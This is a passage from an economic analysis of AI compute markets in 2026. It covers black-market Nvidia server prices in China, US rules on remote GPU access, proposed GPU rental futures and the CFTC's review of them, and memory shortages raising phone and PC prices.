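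Most of these figures are asking prices, and many offers turn out to be false. 财经杂志 followed a middleman who spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal. When he waited outside a Shenzhen hotel where a seller was supposedly staying, he found 40 or 50 other middlemen there. With so many people passing on the same offer, dozens of quotes can refer to a single server. Another seller would sell one server only if the buyer also signed for eight more to be delivered later, so even a genuine quote may leave out part of the price.

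A simple calculation suggests how much of a quote could be payment for risk. If a smuggler pays $550,000 per server and loses a share q of them to seizure, the break-even price is

break-even price = $550,000 ÷ (1 − q)

At the October quote of about $2.5 million, q is 78%. If smugglers lose a smaller share of their servers than that, the rest of the markup has to cover bribes, middlemen, the risk of prison and profit. Nobody outside the trade knows how the money is split among these.

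The university's notice is better evidence, although it doesn't confirm delivery. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on an American trade blacklist, named a supplier for two H200 cards at about $65,000 each. That is far below the $112,000 per GPU implied by the server offer from the same month. China therefore has no single H200 price either, though the difference doesn't necessarily mean that someone overpaid, because servers have faster links between their GPUs and the two figures come from very different kinds of source.

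The H200 server offer was about three times the price of a year earlier, even though Washington had since opened a legal route. A 25% tariff explains very little of that rise. Beijing's refusal to approve large-scale imports probably explains more, since releasing even part of the reported stock in Hong Kong would give buyers an alternative to smugglers.

Buyers who can't get new chips turn to old ones. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2020, tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Public prices for Chinese-made accelerators are scarcer. Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H20 freely in May 2024, when Reuters reported that distributors were selling some H20s for over 10% less than Huawei's competing chip, the Ascend 910B, because H20s were plentiful.

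### Renting on the other side of the border

A company in China can rent a B300 in Malaysia and send its work over the internet, which should limit what it will pay for a smuggled server. At $3 million for an eight-GPU server, each GPU costs $375,000. At an American rate of $7.19 an hour, the same money would rent a GPU for about 52,000 hours, or six years of continuous use, and the owner of a smuggled server must also pay for power. Companies that pay $3 million presumably can't rent enough abroad, need to keep their data in China, or fear that a foreign provider will cut them off.

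Until November 2026, American law left this option largely open because export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their remote use (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and some of that training may have taken place in foreign data centres. Nvidia had already limited such rentals by requiring its cloud partners to do 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

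In mid-November the government issued a rule to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, describes it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments. Foreign data centres must now check who their customers are and who owns those customers. Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a new licence, and companies with sales under way have 90 days to get one, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Some sellers go further by refusing to supply any neocloud that rents to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

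If foreign rentals had been holding Chinese prices down, closing the route should have pushed rents up in China and down elsewhere, and it was followed by both changes. B300 rents in China rose nearly 10% in the two weeks or so after the rule, while the American rent fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, according to 方. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones. Thousands of B300s also went up for resale, Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

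The Chinese customers left the foreign rental market for political reasons, not because of price, so I think this is good evidence that rentals connected the two markets. The size of the effect is uncertain because the American figure starts in October, before the rule, and other customers were also giving up capacity in November. The 7% fall is also small compared with the gaps between published indexes. The report on Chinese rents gives only the change, not the hourly price, so the rental gap between the two countries is unknown.

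The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data centre revenue in the following year. That would be 10–14% of annual sales at the October quarter's rate. Kress expected other customers' demand to make up the loss. If she is right, the rule will mostly change who gets the chips, and Nvidia won't need to cut prices to sell them.

### Why oil gets around an embargo

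Trade barriers have made sanctioned oil cheaper and restricted chips more expensive. After the European Union stopped buying most Russian seaborne crude in December 2022, Russia had fewer buyers, and its main export grade sold for roughly $30 a barrel less than Brent for a time. Refineries in India and China took much of it, and the discount compensated them for longer voyages and legal risk. Chip controls instead reduce the number of sellers available to restricted buyers, so we would expect those buyers to pay more even if chips were a perfect commodity.

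The 1973 oil embargo is a fairer comparison, because Arab producers aimed it at particular buyers, chiefly the United States and the Netherlands. Oil companies sent those countries crude from other producers and sent Arab crude to everyone else. The price of oil roughly quadrupled (ornncompute, *On Sovereign Compute*). The increase was worldwide, so the embargoed countries didn't pay five times as much as their neighbours.

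Chips can't swap destinations as easily as oil. Nvidia and its main rivals are all American, so the same US law covers nearly every alternative except Huawei's chips, which need adapted software. A refinery needs nothing more from the producer once it has the oil, but a server's owner may need repairs, replacement parts and software updates for years. Nvidia has said it won't service or support B300 systems diverted to a banned destination. A cloud company has even more control, since it can end a customer's access at any time.

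Buyers offer millions for servers that lose Nvidia's support, so the servers are evidently still useful without it. Smuggling also reroutes some supply around trade barriers, as oil tankers did in 1973. Brokers buy servers legally in one country and send them on to another, and one vendor in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that he also sells to Russians and Iranians. But rerouting multiplies the price of a B300, while it added only a modest amount to the cost of oil.

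### What governments buy for themselves

Several governments are also buying accelerators, or funding data centres for them, so that their researchers and companies don't depend on foreign suppliers. According to ornncompute, whose publisher sells GPU price indexes, such stockpiling is likely to make prices more volatile, as it did for rare earth metals after China restricted exports in 2010. Government buyers may well care less about price than companies do, and any GPUs they reserve for domestic users don't reach the world market.

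For now, though, the quantities are small. India is building a national pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, about as many as one AI laboratory can rent in a single large contract. Canada has announced a $2 billion programme, equal to about two days of Nvidia's data centre sales in the July quarter. The public money Europe has committed to seven planned AI "gigafactories" equals about one day of those sales. Japan's plan is much larger, at 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) by 2030, but five American companies may spend more than $800 billion in 2026 alone.

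Governments also subsidize chip factories, which should eventually lower prices by adding supply. The United States has set aside $39 billion for these subsidies.

Governments have more influence over what private companies buy. Chinese officials reportedly told companies to prioritize domestic processors for running AI models, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. If the reported stock of H200s in Hong Kong is close to 600,000, Beijing is holding back about sixteen times as many GPUs as India plans for its national pool.

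## Evidence from futures markets and their regulators

A futures contract is a practical test of whether something is a commodity. Before an exchange can list one on GPU-hours, it has to define a standard GPU-hour, choose a price that both sides will accept as final, and find both sellers and buyers. By early December 2026, small contracts on GPU rental prices were trading on one American exchange, but CME Group, the largest futures exchange company, was still waiting for its regulator to approve two GPU contracts of its own.

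Many new futures contracts fail, even for ordinary commodities. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), cites a 1984 history of futures markets by the economist Dennis Carlton. Carlton argued that futures contracts do best when prices are uncertain, many firms have a stake in them, and the prices of slightly different varieties move together. GPU rents are uncertain, but it is less clear that rents for different GPUs move together, since the B200's implied rent rose in the last week of November while the B300's fell.

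### What CME plans to list

CME's two contracts cover Nvidia's H100 and B200. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), they would trade on NYMEX, the exchange that also lists the main US crude oil futures contract. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU rented around the clock for an average month. The smallest price change is one cent an hour, or $7.30 per contract. CME would list contracts for 36 consecutive months, so a company could fix a price up to three years ahead.

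Nobody delivers a GPU. At the end of the month, one side pays the other the difference between the price they agreed and Silicon Data's rental index:

payment to the buyer = 730 × (index at settlement − agreed price)

If the result is negative, the buyer pays the seller. At $2.74 an hour, one H100 contract covers about $2,000 of rent. A customer who isn't a CME member would pay $5.50 to trade it electronically and $1.35 at settlement, together about 0.3% of that rent. To hedge 1,000 H100s for a year, a company would need 12,000 contracts covering about $24 million of rent.

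The indexes measure on-demand rates at neoclouds and exclude hyperscalers, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. This makes the underlying good more uniform, because hyperscalers often charge two or three times as much for an H100. But a company that rents from Amazon would be hedging with other sellers' prices. CME Group (2026) still expects AI developers and hyperscalers to use the contracts to lock in their costs. Hyperscalers do rent from neoclouds, but mostly under private multi-year contracts, whose prices can move quite differently from on-demand rates.

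### Rival contracts on rival indexes

Chmiel (2026) reports in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* that CME, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) and a newer company, Architect, are developing contracts around different price benchmarks. ICE, which runs the Brent futures market, plans to use Ornn's index. Nodal, an exchange that specialises in electricity, is working with the start-up Compute Desk.

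Kalshi, an American exchange best known for bets on elections and sport, was the first to launch. On 14 July 2026 it introduced contracts on the hourly rent of a B200, H200 or A100 (Smalera, 2026, *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI’s exposure may be different*). They run for weeks or months, up to a year ahead, and settle on Ornn's index. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, predicted that compute futures would eventually dwarf oil futures. Smalera wrote two days after the launch and gave no trading volumes, so we can't tell whether Kalshi's prices reflect the opinions of many traders or mostly the quotes of one or two firms.

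*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, has questioned why his contracts need a long review when Kalshi already offers something similar. His complaint has some merit, because an index that someone can manipulate is a problem on either exchange. But a regulator might reasonably be more careful with a contract meant for large companies and their lenders, since a bad settlement price could cause them much bigger losses.

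Futures traders usually gather in one contract because it's easiest to trade where everyone else does. If that happens with GPUs, the index used by that contract will probably become the standard, even if a rival index measures rental prices better. Which index becomes the standard will matter a lot as long as the indexes disagree as widely as they do now.

### What a hedge covers

Suppose a start-up rents one H100 at $2.60 an hour and worries that its rent will rise. The index is at $2.50, and the start-up buys one contract at that price.

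| | Before | At settlement | Effect over 730 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | $2.50 | $3.00 | $365 gain on the contract |
| The start-up's own rent | $2.60 | $3.40 | $584 of extra cost |
| Left uncovered | | | $219 |

The contract covers just over 60% of the increase. The remaining $219 comes from basis risk, the risk that a hedger's own price moves differently from the index.

The start-up could have bought more contracts. Its rent rose 80 cents while the index rose 50 cents, so 1.6 contracts per GPU would have covered everything, and a company with ten GPUs could have bought 16. But it would have had to know that ratio in advance. Past prices can give an estimate, and the usual measure of how good the hedge can be is the correlation, ρ, between changes in the rent and changes in the futures price. With the best choice of contracts, the share of the rent's volatility that remains is

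remaining volatility = √(1 − ρ²)

A hedge leaves 31% of the volatility in rent when the correlation between the index and the rent is 0.95, and 60% when it is 0.8. Much of the risk can therefore remain even when the two usually move in the same direction.

Contract and spot rental prices sometimes move in opposite directions. Citing SemiAnalysis, Smalera reports that one-year contract prices rose about 38% over six months while listed spot prices fell about 28%. A customer who expected to renew a one-year contract and had hedged with futures on the spot price would have paid more rent and lost money on the hedge. SemiAnalysis's composite index barely moved between October 2025 and March 2026, so the size of the loss depends on the index and the dates, but the hedge would not have helped on either measure.

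Neoclouds have the opposite problem, because they sell futures to protect themselves against falling rents. Between early September and early December 2026, Ornn's B200 index rose by $2.54 an hour and SemiAnalysis's by $1.10. If a neocloud's rents had followed SemiAnalysis's index but it had sold a contract on Ornn's at the September price, it would have lost $1,854 per GPU on the contract for the month and collected only $803 more in rent, leaving it $1,051 worse off.

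The neocloud would also have needed cash before its customers paid. Exchanges collect losses on futures every day, so that nobody builds up a debt they can't pay. To lock in three years of rent on 10,000 GPUs, a neocloud would have to sell 360,000 contracts. If all the futures prices then rose by $1, it would have to pay about $263 million immediately, but the higher rents would arrive over three years. A hyperscaler could easily borrow that much, but a neocloud with large debts might not be able to.

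Even without basis risk, futures don't protect a buyer from a price increase that traders already expect. If the start-up had bought its contract at $2.80 because traders foresaw a shortage, it would have gained only $146 when the index reached $3.00.

The other limit matters more for access to chips. When sellers ration chips instead of raising prices, a buyer's main risk is being unable to get them, and a cash-settled contract doesn't cover that. In early 2026, on-demand H100s sold out while their posted prices hardly changed, so a contract based on those prices would have paid almost nothing to a start-up that couldn't find a GPU. Futures insure against a high price, and they work best when anyone willing to pay that price can get the good.

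### Who would take each side

Start-ups and other short-term renters would naturally buy futures, and neoclouds would sell them. Lenders might sell them too, since they often accept GPUs as collateral and lose if rents collapse. But the biggest users of computing may have little reason to trade. Long contracts shield OpenAI and similar companies from the hourly price. Smalera argues that they face a different risk, because they have promised to pay for years and may not need all the capacity, or cheaper chips may arrive. A GPU future would cover part of that risk, but only as far ahead as people trade it.

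Smalera cites Reflection AI as a company exposed to the hourly price. Reflection is a young laboratory that has agreed to rent more than $1 billion of computing from the neocloud Nebius through 2029. The example doesn't fit the argument very well, because a contract that long probably fixes much of the price. If even young companies commit for years once they grow, the firms that most need a hedge are small, and their orders alone may not support a large market.

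Professional traders can fill some of the gap. The trading firm Jump has formed a team and plans to quote prices continuously in CME's contracts, while its rival DRW plans to use three teams, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026). DRW also backs Silicon Data. A firm that trades a contract and owns part of the company that calculates the contract's settlement price needs to keep its trading strictly separate from that calculation.

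Don Wilson, DRW's founder, thinks hedging would lower the cost of capital for AI (Kutler, 2026, *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*). This is plausible. A neocloud that borrows $100 million against uncertain rents might pay 12% interest. If it could sell its next three years of rent in advance, a lender might accept 10%. The neocloud would save $2 million in the first year and perhaps buy more GPUs, and the added supply would help all renters, including those who never trade futures.

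Nvidia already provides a version of this service when it promises to rent a neocloud's unsold hours at a minimum price. But Nvidia chooses which neoclouds to help, while a futures exchange would accept anyone who could pay the deposit. Futures would therefore make neoclouds' access to finance depend less on their relationship with Nvidia, even if their access to chips still depended on that relationship.

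### What the regulator asked

In August 2026 the CFTC published a request for comment on compute derivatives. The request proposes no rules, but it states the agency's preliminary view that compute "may not yet exhibit" the fungibility, standardisation and liquidity usually found in goods with a futures market.

The CFTC's reasons include the secrecy of private deals and wide price differences between providers, regions and contract types. The industry also hasn't agreed on the underlying good, which could be an hour on a particular chip or a quantity of AI output. The agency thinks a futures market would probably have to standardise these features, both in the index and in any computing that a seller must physically deliver.

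American law allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For contracts that settle in cash, the CFTC's guidance calls for a reliable, timely and public settlement price from a liquid market that is itself hard to manipulate. The agency expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first because delivering computing would be difficult. The accuracy of the price index is especially important in these contracts because a false price report directly changes the payment, whereas it wouldn't change what a crude oil buyer receives if the contract lets them insist on barrels.

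The CFTC is particularly concerned about large suppliers. It asks what would stop a provider from moving the settlement price by changing its advertised rate, shifting capacity onto or away from a marketplace whose trades feed the index, or making or refusing deals while the index is collecting prices. It also asks whether exchanges should have to arrange to share information with every marketplace and provider that contributes to an index.

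The CFTC also asks some even more basic questions, including whether anyone has independently checked the transaction data, whether the agency should allow a contract to settle on data it can't observe or verify itself, and whether providers would publish different prices, or hide more of them, once money depended on the index. For each way of buying computing, from on-demand hours to long commitments, it asks how much is traded, how many separate parties trade, and whether any price becomes public. The answers would help test most claims about GPU prices, even if no one ever trades futures.

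The CFTC has to judge the reliability of a market that its chairman wants to succeed. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), chairman Michael Selig said that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute". The request also cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended improving the financial market for computing so that start-ups and academics could get access to computing power.

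### Two delays

On 21 September the CFTC told CME that its contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended the review by 45 days to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). That ended CME's plan to start trading on 5 October. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, called the extra scrutiny normal for a new derivatives market.

CFTC rules give the agency 45 days to review a contract when an exchange asks for approval, and another 45 if the contract is novel or complex. It can take longer only if the exchange agrees in writing. CME announced the contracts' terms on 11 August, 90 days before 9 November, so the agency had evidently used all the time it could take without CME's consent.

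CME gave that consent on 4 November, agreeing to another 60 days, according to documents seen by The Information and relayed by 金融界. Sixty days from 9 November would end on 8 January 2027, but the Financial Times reported that the extension would last at least 60 days, so trading could begin later. The newspaper also reported that the CFTC planned more meetings with the firms that publish price benchmarks. The agency hadn't formally announced the decision at the time.

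CME's condition was that other regulated exchanges not list similar contracts during the extra 60 days. This would protect CME from losing the market to ICE or another rival while it waits. It would also leave Kalshi's existing contracts with less competition, so companies that want to hedge now would have fewer choices.

### Objections and replies

The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The sharpest disagreement is over how cheaply a trader could distort an index.

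Andrawes Bahou, chief executive of Compute Desk, warned the agency that traders would probably manipulate any index built from on-demand and short-term rentals, according to 金融界. He argued that these markets have few prices and little trading, so a little money can move them. Compute Desk is working on a rival contract and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but a simple calculation supports his argument.

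Suppose an index averages the prices of 100,000 GPU-hours rented each day. A trader who pays $1 above the market price for 10,000 of those hours spends an extra $10,000 and raises the day's average by 10 cents. If futures settled on that single day's average, someone holding 5,000 contracts of 730 GPU-hours each would gain $365,000.

Careful contract design would make such manipulation much harder. If the contract settled on a 30-day average, the trader would have to overpay every day, at a total cost of $300,000, to earn the same $365,000. If the exchange also limited each trader to 4,000 contracts, the gain would fall to $292,000 and the scheme would lose money. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the CFTC asks how much trading each index is based on and how to set position limits. Manipulation would become more expensive as the rental market grew and more profitable as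 the futures market grew.

A provider with no GPUs left to rent could also move an index of advertised rates at no cost, because it can raise its posted price without losing customers. Filters that remove extreme quotes would catch a sudden jump to $20, but they probably wouldn't catch several providers each adding 30 cents.

Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, agrees that compute futures could be useful but worries about trades between related companies. In a thin market, these companies could rent to each other to make demand look higher than it is. An index of completed rentals avoids relying on posted prices that nobody pays, but these rentals could still distort it. The concern is plausible because Nvidia owns shares in companies that buy its chips and has promised to rent computing time from some of them.

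Supporters mostly reply that existing safeguards can deal with these problems. Lai (2026), in *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*, reports that Ornn's comment recommended applying current law in a flexible, principles-based way while keeping the established protections against manipulation. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants an entirely new set of rules, but on its own it doesn't answer Bahou's objection that some indexes would fail the test in the current rules.

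The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that without an American futures market, price discovery could move abroad or scatter across many platforms. This is a good reason for the CFTC to decide soon, but it doesn't make any particular index more reliable. Li has made a more modest case that futures let a company separate the risk of market price changes from the risks of its own business, though they can't fix weak demand or bad investments. Whether futures separate these risks depends on how closely the index follows what that company pays.

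The Hyperliquid Policy Center, a group linked to a cryptocurrency exchange, wants the CFTC to allow contracts on both GPU rents and the price of AI output, according to *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (EconoTimes, 2026). It also supports "perpetual" futures, with case-by-case review and standards for benchmarks and surveillance (Srinivasan, *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*, 2026). A perpetual contract has no end date, and regular payments between buyers and sellers keep its price close to the index. Traders like having everyone in a single contract, but a perpetual is less useful to a start-up that wants to fix its rent for next June, because it tracks today's price and gives no separate price for June.

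### An hour or a token?

CME gives each chip model its own contract, so it doesn't have to compare different chips. But chips, unlike crude oil, become outdated. The H100 came out in 2022. If its contracts start in 2027 and extend three years ahead, there may be too few H100s for rent by 2030 to support an index.

A common unit such as the H100-equivalent would last longer, but it needs a conversion rate between chips, and a fixed rate wouldn't track market prices. In spring 2026, the H200's rent fell from 88% to 64% of the B200's within six weeks. A contract that let sellers deliver either chip at the earlier rate would then have overvalued the H200 by more than a third, and every seller would have delivered H200s. Oil traders solve the same problem with differentials that change daily. Compute contracts could work the same way, with one chip as the benchmark and a floating premium or discount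 for the others, but only if enough people traded the benchmark chip.

Others would trade tokens. *AI Token Futures Market* defines a "standard inference token" as the unit of its proposed contract, and *The Graded Kilobyte* also proposes a market in inference. The CFTC also mentions a stated volume of tokens as a possible underlying good. Most companies that use AI want its output and don't care whether it comes from an H100, a TPU or a Trainium chip, so a token contract could combine hardware that no GPU index covers, and it wouldn't become obsolete with any one chip.

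But a token from a weak model is worth less than one from a strong model. Even the amount of text in a token varies. If one model splits a page into 700 tokens and another splits it into 900, the second costs 29% more per page at the same price per token. Speed and the length of the question also matter. A grade would have to cover all of this, and someone would have to revise it with each new generation of models.

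A few companies set the token prices of the leading closed models, so the payout of a contract on one of those prices would depend on a single firm's decision. Open models suit a futures contract better because anyone with suitable hardware can run the same model and compete on price. In that respect, tokens from a widely used open model may be closer to a commodity than GPU-hours are. But customers move to newer models even faster than to newer chips, so a three-year contract is hard to imagine.

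Tokens would not suit everyone who needs a hedge, either. Better software can reduce the computing needed to produce a token while the GPU's rent stays the same, so a neocloud that earns the rent would gain or lose money on a token hedge for reasons unrelated to its income. GPU-hours are the better unit for the neocloud. Tokens are better for a company that buys AI output, because it wants protection against changes in the token price. The two kinds of contract could exist side by side, as crude oil and petrol futures do.

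### Electricity, gas and bandwidth

The most encouraging precedent is electricity, which has a futures market even though it is as hard to store as a GPU-hour. It is also the only precedent the CFTC describes in its request.

NYMEX launched the first American electricity futures in 1996, for delivery at two points in the western United States, and withdrew them a few years later because hardly anyone traded them. Contracts that settle in cash on prices from grid operators did much better. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, takes offers from generators and bids from buyers and calculates a public price for each location. It doesn't own power plants, so it gains nothing from a higher price.

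Compute has no equivalent of PJM, the US grid operator that runs public auctions for electricity. Private firms collect GPU rental prices from sellers and marketplaces that choose to provide them, and no authority requires Amazon or CoreWeave to offer capacity in a public auction. Unlike a power grid, data centres can run without such an operator, so a public auction for computing would have to come from new regulation or from an agreement among companies that currently gain from keeping their prices private.

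Natural gas price indexes work more like compute indexes. In the early 2000s, traders at several American energy companies reported false deals to index publishers, including Platts, to benefit their own positions. The CFTC collected about $300 million in penalties. Gas is a commodity by any ordinary standard, so a good can be a commodity even if its price index is manipulated. The main gas futures contract survived, partly because it settled through physical delivery at a pipeline hub in Louisiana and didn't depend on those reports.

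Internet bandwidth is a discouraging precedent for trading compute. In December 1999 the energy company Enron made what it called the first commodity bandwidth trade, a one-month lease of a standard line between New York and Los Angeles. Like compute, bandwidth was worthless if it went unused, got cheaper as technology improved, and was owned mostly by large companies. Telecoms firms had built far too much of it, and prices collapsed. Enron, the market's main promoter, went bankrupt in December 2001, and bandwidth trading largely disappeared. The glut and Enron's fraud make it hard to know whether bandwidth would otherwise have worked as a commodity, but the market had depended heavily on one firm's willingness to trade.

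## Evidence from other buyers: who pays more, waits or goes without

Large AI orders also affect people who will never own or rent an accelerator. IDC, a research firm that tracks sales of electronic devices, expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% each. A cloud company may ask start-ups that rent GPUs to pay a year's rent in advance, or may have no GPUs available.

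The remedy depends on whether a buyer faces a higher price or rationing. More money helps a buyer who can't afford the price, but it may not help one who can pay but didn't sign a contract months ago, before the supply was promised to others.

### Phones and PCs

IDC's December 2026 forecast is cited from *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan, 2026) and *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). The 2025 figures for phone prices and PCs are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

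| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped, millions | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Of these, under $200 | 533 | | about 180 |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped, millions | 296 | 255 | 227 |

Shipments of phones under $200 fall by about 353 million over the two years, but total shipments fall by only 314 million. Shipments above $200 therefore rise slightly, from 734 million to 773 million. Some of those are probably models that used to cost less than $200, as when a phone's price rises from $180 in 2025 to $230 in 2027. Other buyers will keep an old phone for longer or buy a used one, and neither appears in shipment figures. The number of people who go without a phone is therefore much smaller than 353 million, though nobody has measured it.

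The average price is misleading for a similar reason. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no phone gets more expensive. If phones under $200 sold for $130 on average in 2025, the others must have averaged about $690. At those prices, the 2027 mix of phones would average about $585, 29% above the 2025 average. The change in mix could therefore explain more than half of the two-year increase. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because it also counts models that crossed the $200 line when their prices went up. Someone who buys the same model again faces something closer to the 10–30% increases that IDC expects from the major brands.

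Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up so much of their cost. Baburajan cites Counterpoint's estimate that memory now accounts for 54% of the component cost of a low-end phone, up from 20% in the third quarter of 2025. If the other components cost the same as before, memory must have become 4.7 times as expensive, close to the rise in conventional DRAM contract prices up to mid-2026. A set of components that used to cost $100 would now cost $174. If memory had been only 10% of the original cost, the same increase in memory prices would have raised the total by 37%.

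Makers of the cheapest phones had almost no profit to absorb this. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reports that 173 million phones under $100 shipped in 2025, and that shipments in that group fell almost 60% year on year in the second quarter of 2026. The IDC analysts expected emerging markets to shrink by over 20% in 2026. Buyers in countries such as the United States and Britain can more often spread the cost of an expensive phone over interest-free instalments.

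The same thing is happening to PCs, and *Think PC prices are bad now* (Hunt, 2026) reports that low-end machines are the hardest hit. Lenovo, Dell, HP, Acer and ASUS had already warned customers of 15–20% price increases, according to Slashdot's *AI's Hunger For Memory Chips Could Shrink Smartphone and PC Sales*. IDC expects average PC prices to rise another 15.7% in 2027 and told shoppers that the 2026 holiday season might be their last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price.

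IDC has changed its forecasts a lot. Its pessimistic case for 2026 was once a fall of up to 5% in phone shipments, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*. In February, IDC (2026) forecast a 12.9% fall, followed by slight growth in 2027. That would have left the 2027 market about 11% smaller than in 2025, while the December forecast implies it will be 25% smaller. But phone shipments have already fallen sharply. In the third quarter of 2026, they were 22% lower than a year earlier according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), and 20% lower on Counterpoint's preliminary count.

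### Which device makers get memory

IDC estimates that multiyear supply agreements and committed AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and flash memory capacity. This is roughly how much memory is out of reach for a device maker without a contract. People often quote the estimate as AI's share, but supply agreements can also cover customers outside AI, such as the car-industry firms that signed with Micron, and AI companies buy memory beyond what they have committed to.

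According to Slashdot's summary of IDC's analysis, Apple and Samsung had secured components up to 24 months ahead, while Xiaomi, Realme and Transsion, which earn little on each phone, would be hit hardest. Tech Newsday reports that IDC expected a similar split among PC makers, with Dell, HP, Lenovo and ASUS coping better than small regional brands because of their size and long-term agreements.

Sales have followed this pattern. *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Apple and Samsung were the only phone makers to gain market share in the third quarter. IDC expects Android shipments to fall 15.8% in 2027 and iPhone shipments only 2.8%. But contracts may not be the reason. Apple sells expensive phones, in which memory is a smaller share of the price, so it would probably have gained share even if every maker could buy all the memory it wanted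 at the same price. To separate the two effects, we would need to compare makers of similar phones, some with contracts and some without.

The best evidence of actual rationing comes from early 2026. Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the phone-processor company Qualcomm, said the problem was "not just the price" and that memory availability would determine the size of the phone market (China Daily (2026)). Qualcomm loses sales when its customers can't get memory, so it has a reason to blame the shortage for weak results. But it also sells processors to many phone makers, so it is well placed to notice when they can't get enough memory.

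Later in the year, high prices seem to have become the bigger constraint. *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July handset makers were cutting mid-range and low-end models but still hoped the market would shrink by less than 10%. That month DRAMeXchange reported that the flash storage used in phones had become relatively more plentiful because phone makers were ordering less. By the end of November, Samsung was cutting phone production after unsold flagship models had piled up, and Xiaomi was cutting its own production to protect profits, according to TrendForce research that Baburajan summarises. A company with unsold phones has enough memory for the moment but too few customers at the new price.

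The effect on gaming graphics cards is harder to trace because the available evidence concerns their memory, not the cards. In July, DRAMeXchange described demand for graphics memory as disappointing. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card had not brought the orders that memory makers expected, and notebook sales were weak. Graphics memory prices rose anyway because the makers were moving capacity to other products, so gamers face higher costs.

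### Start-ups and small clouds

GPU renters faced much clearer rationing. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A start-up that raised money in March might wait five months, whatever it offered to pay. Some of the largest neoclouds had also stopped renting out single servers, which typically hold eight GPUs, so a team that needed only one server had to look elsewhere.

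Terms were still harsh in July. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) wrote in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that they knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals, some of which wanted up to 100% of the contract's value upfront. Start-ups were signing longer contracts than they wanted, renting fewer GPUs or a different model, and accepting start dates far in the future. This article is also from SemiAnalysis, which may hear more about difficult deals than easy ones.

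To see what full prepayment means, take a start-up that rents 64 GPUs for a year at $6.75 an hour, the price that Nishball and colleagues use for a one-year rental of Nvidia's GB300. The bill is

64 × 8,760 hours × $6.75 = about $3.8 million

If the start-up pays everything on the first day instead of monthly, it pays about six months early on average. At 12% interest, that costs it about 6%, or 40 cents an hour. The start-up can bear that extra cost but may not be able to come up with $3.8 million at once. It also takes on the risk that the neocloud will fail before delivering the hours.

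Companies that run AI models for other businesses can't predict their customers' demand far ahead. Nishball and colleagues found that these companies would rather go without capacity than commit for more than a year. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that some of them had responded by buying hardware. Buying means they don't have to wait to rent chips, but they have to fund the purchase and bear the risk that the chips lose value.

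Small clouds struggle to finance GPUs because lenders want to know who will rent the chips for the next five years, and they prefer a hyperscaler with an excellent credit rating. CoreWeave paid about 5.9% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, while its ordinary five-year bonds yielded about 10%. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising a neocloud's financing cost from 5.6% to 10% would cut its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

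A start-up can therefore lose out to a hyperscaler even when it offers a higher hourly price. Suppose a hyperscaler offers a neocloud $4.00 an hour for five years and a start-up offers $4.30 for one year. The neocloud may be unable to borrow against the start-up's contract, and without the loan it can't buy the GPUs. In an ordinary commodity market, the seller would take the higher price, whoever was paying.

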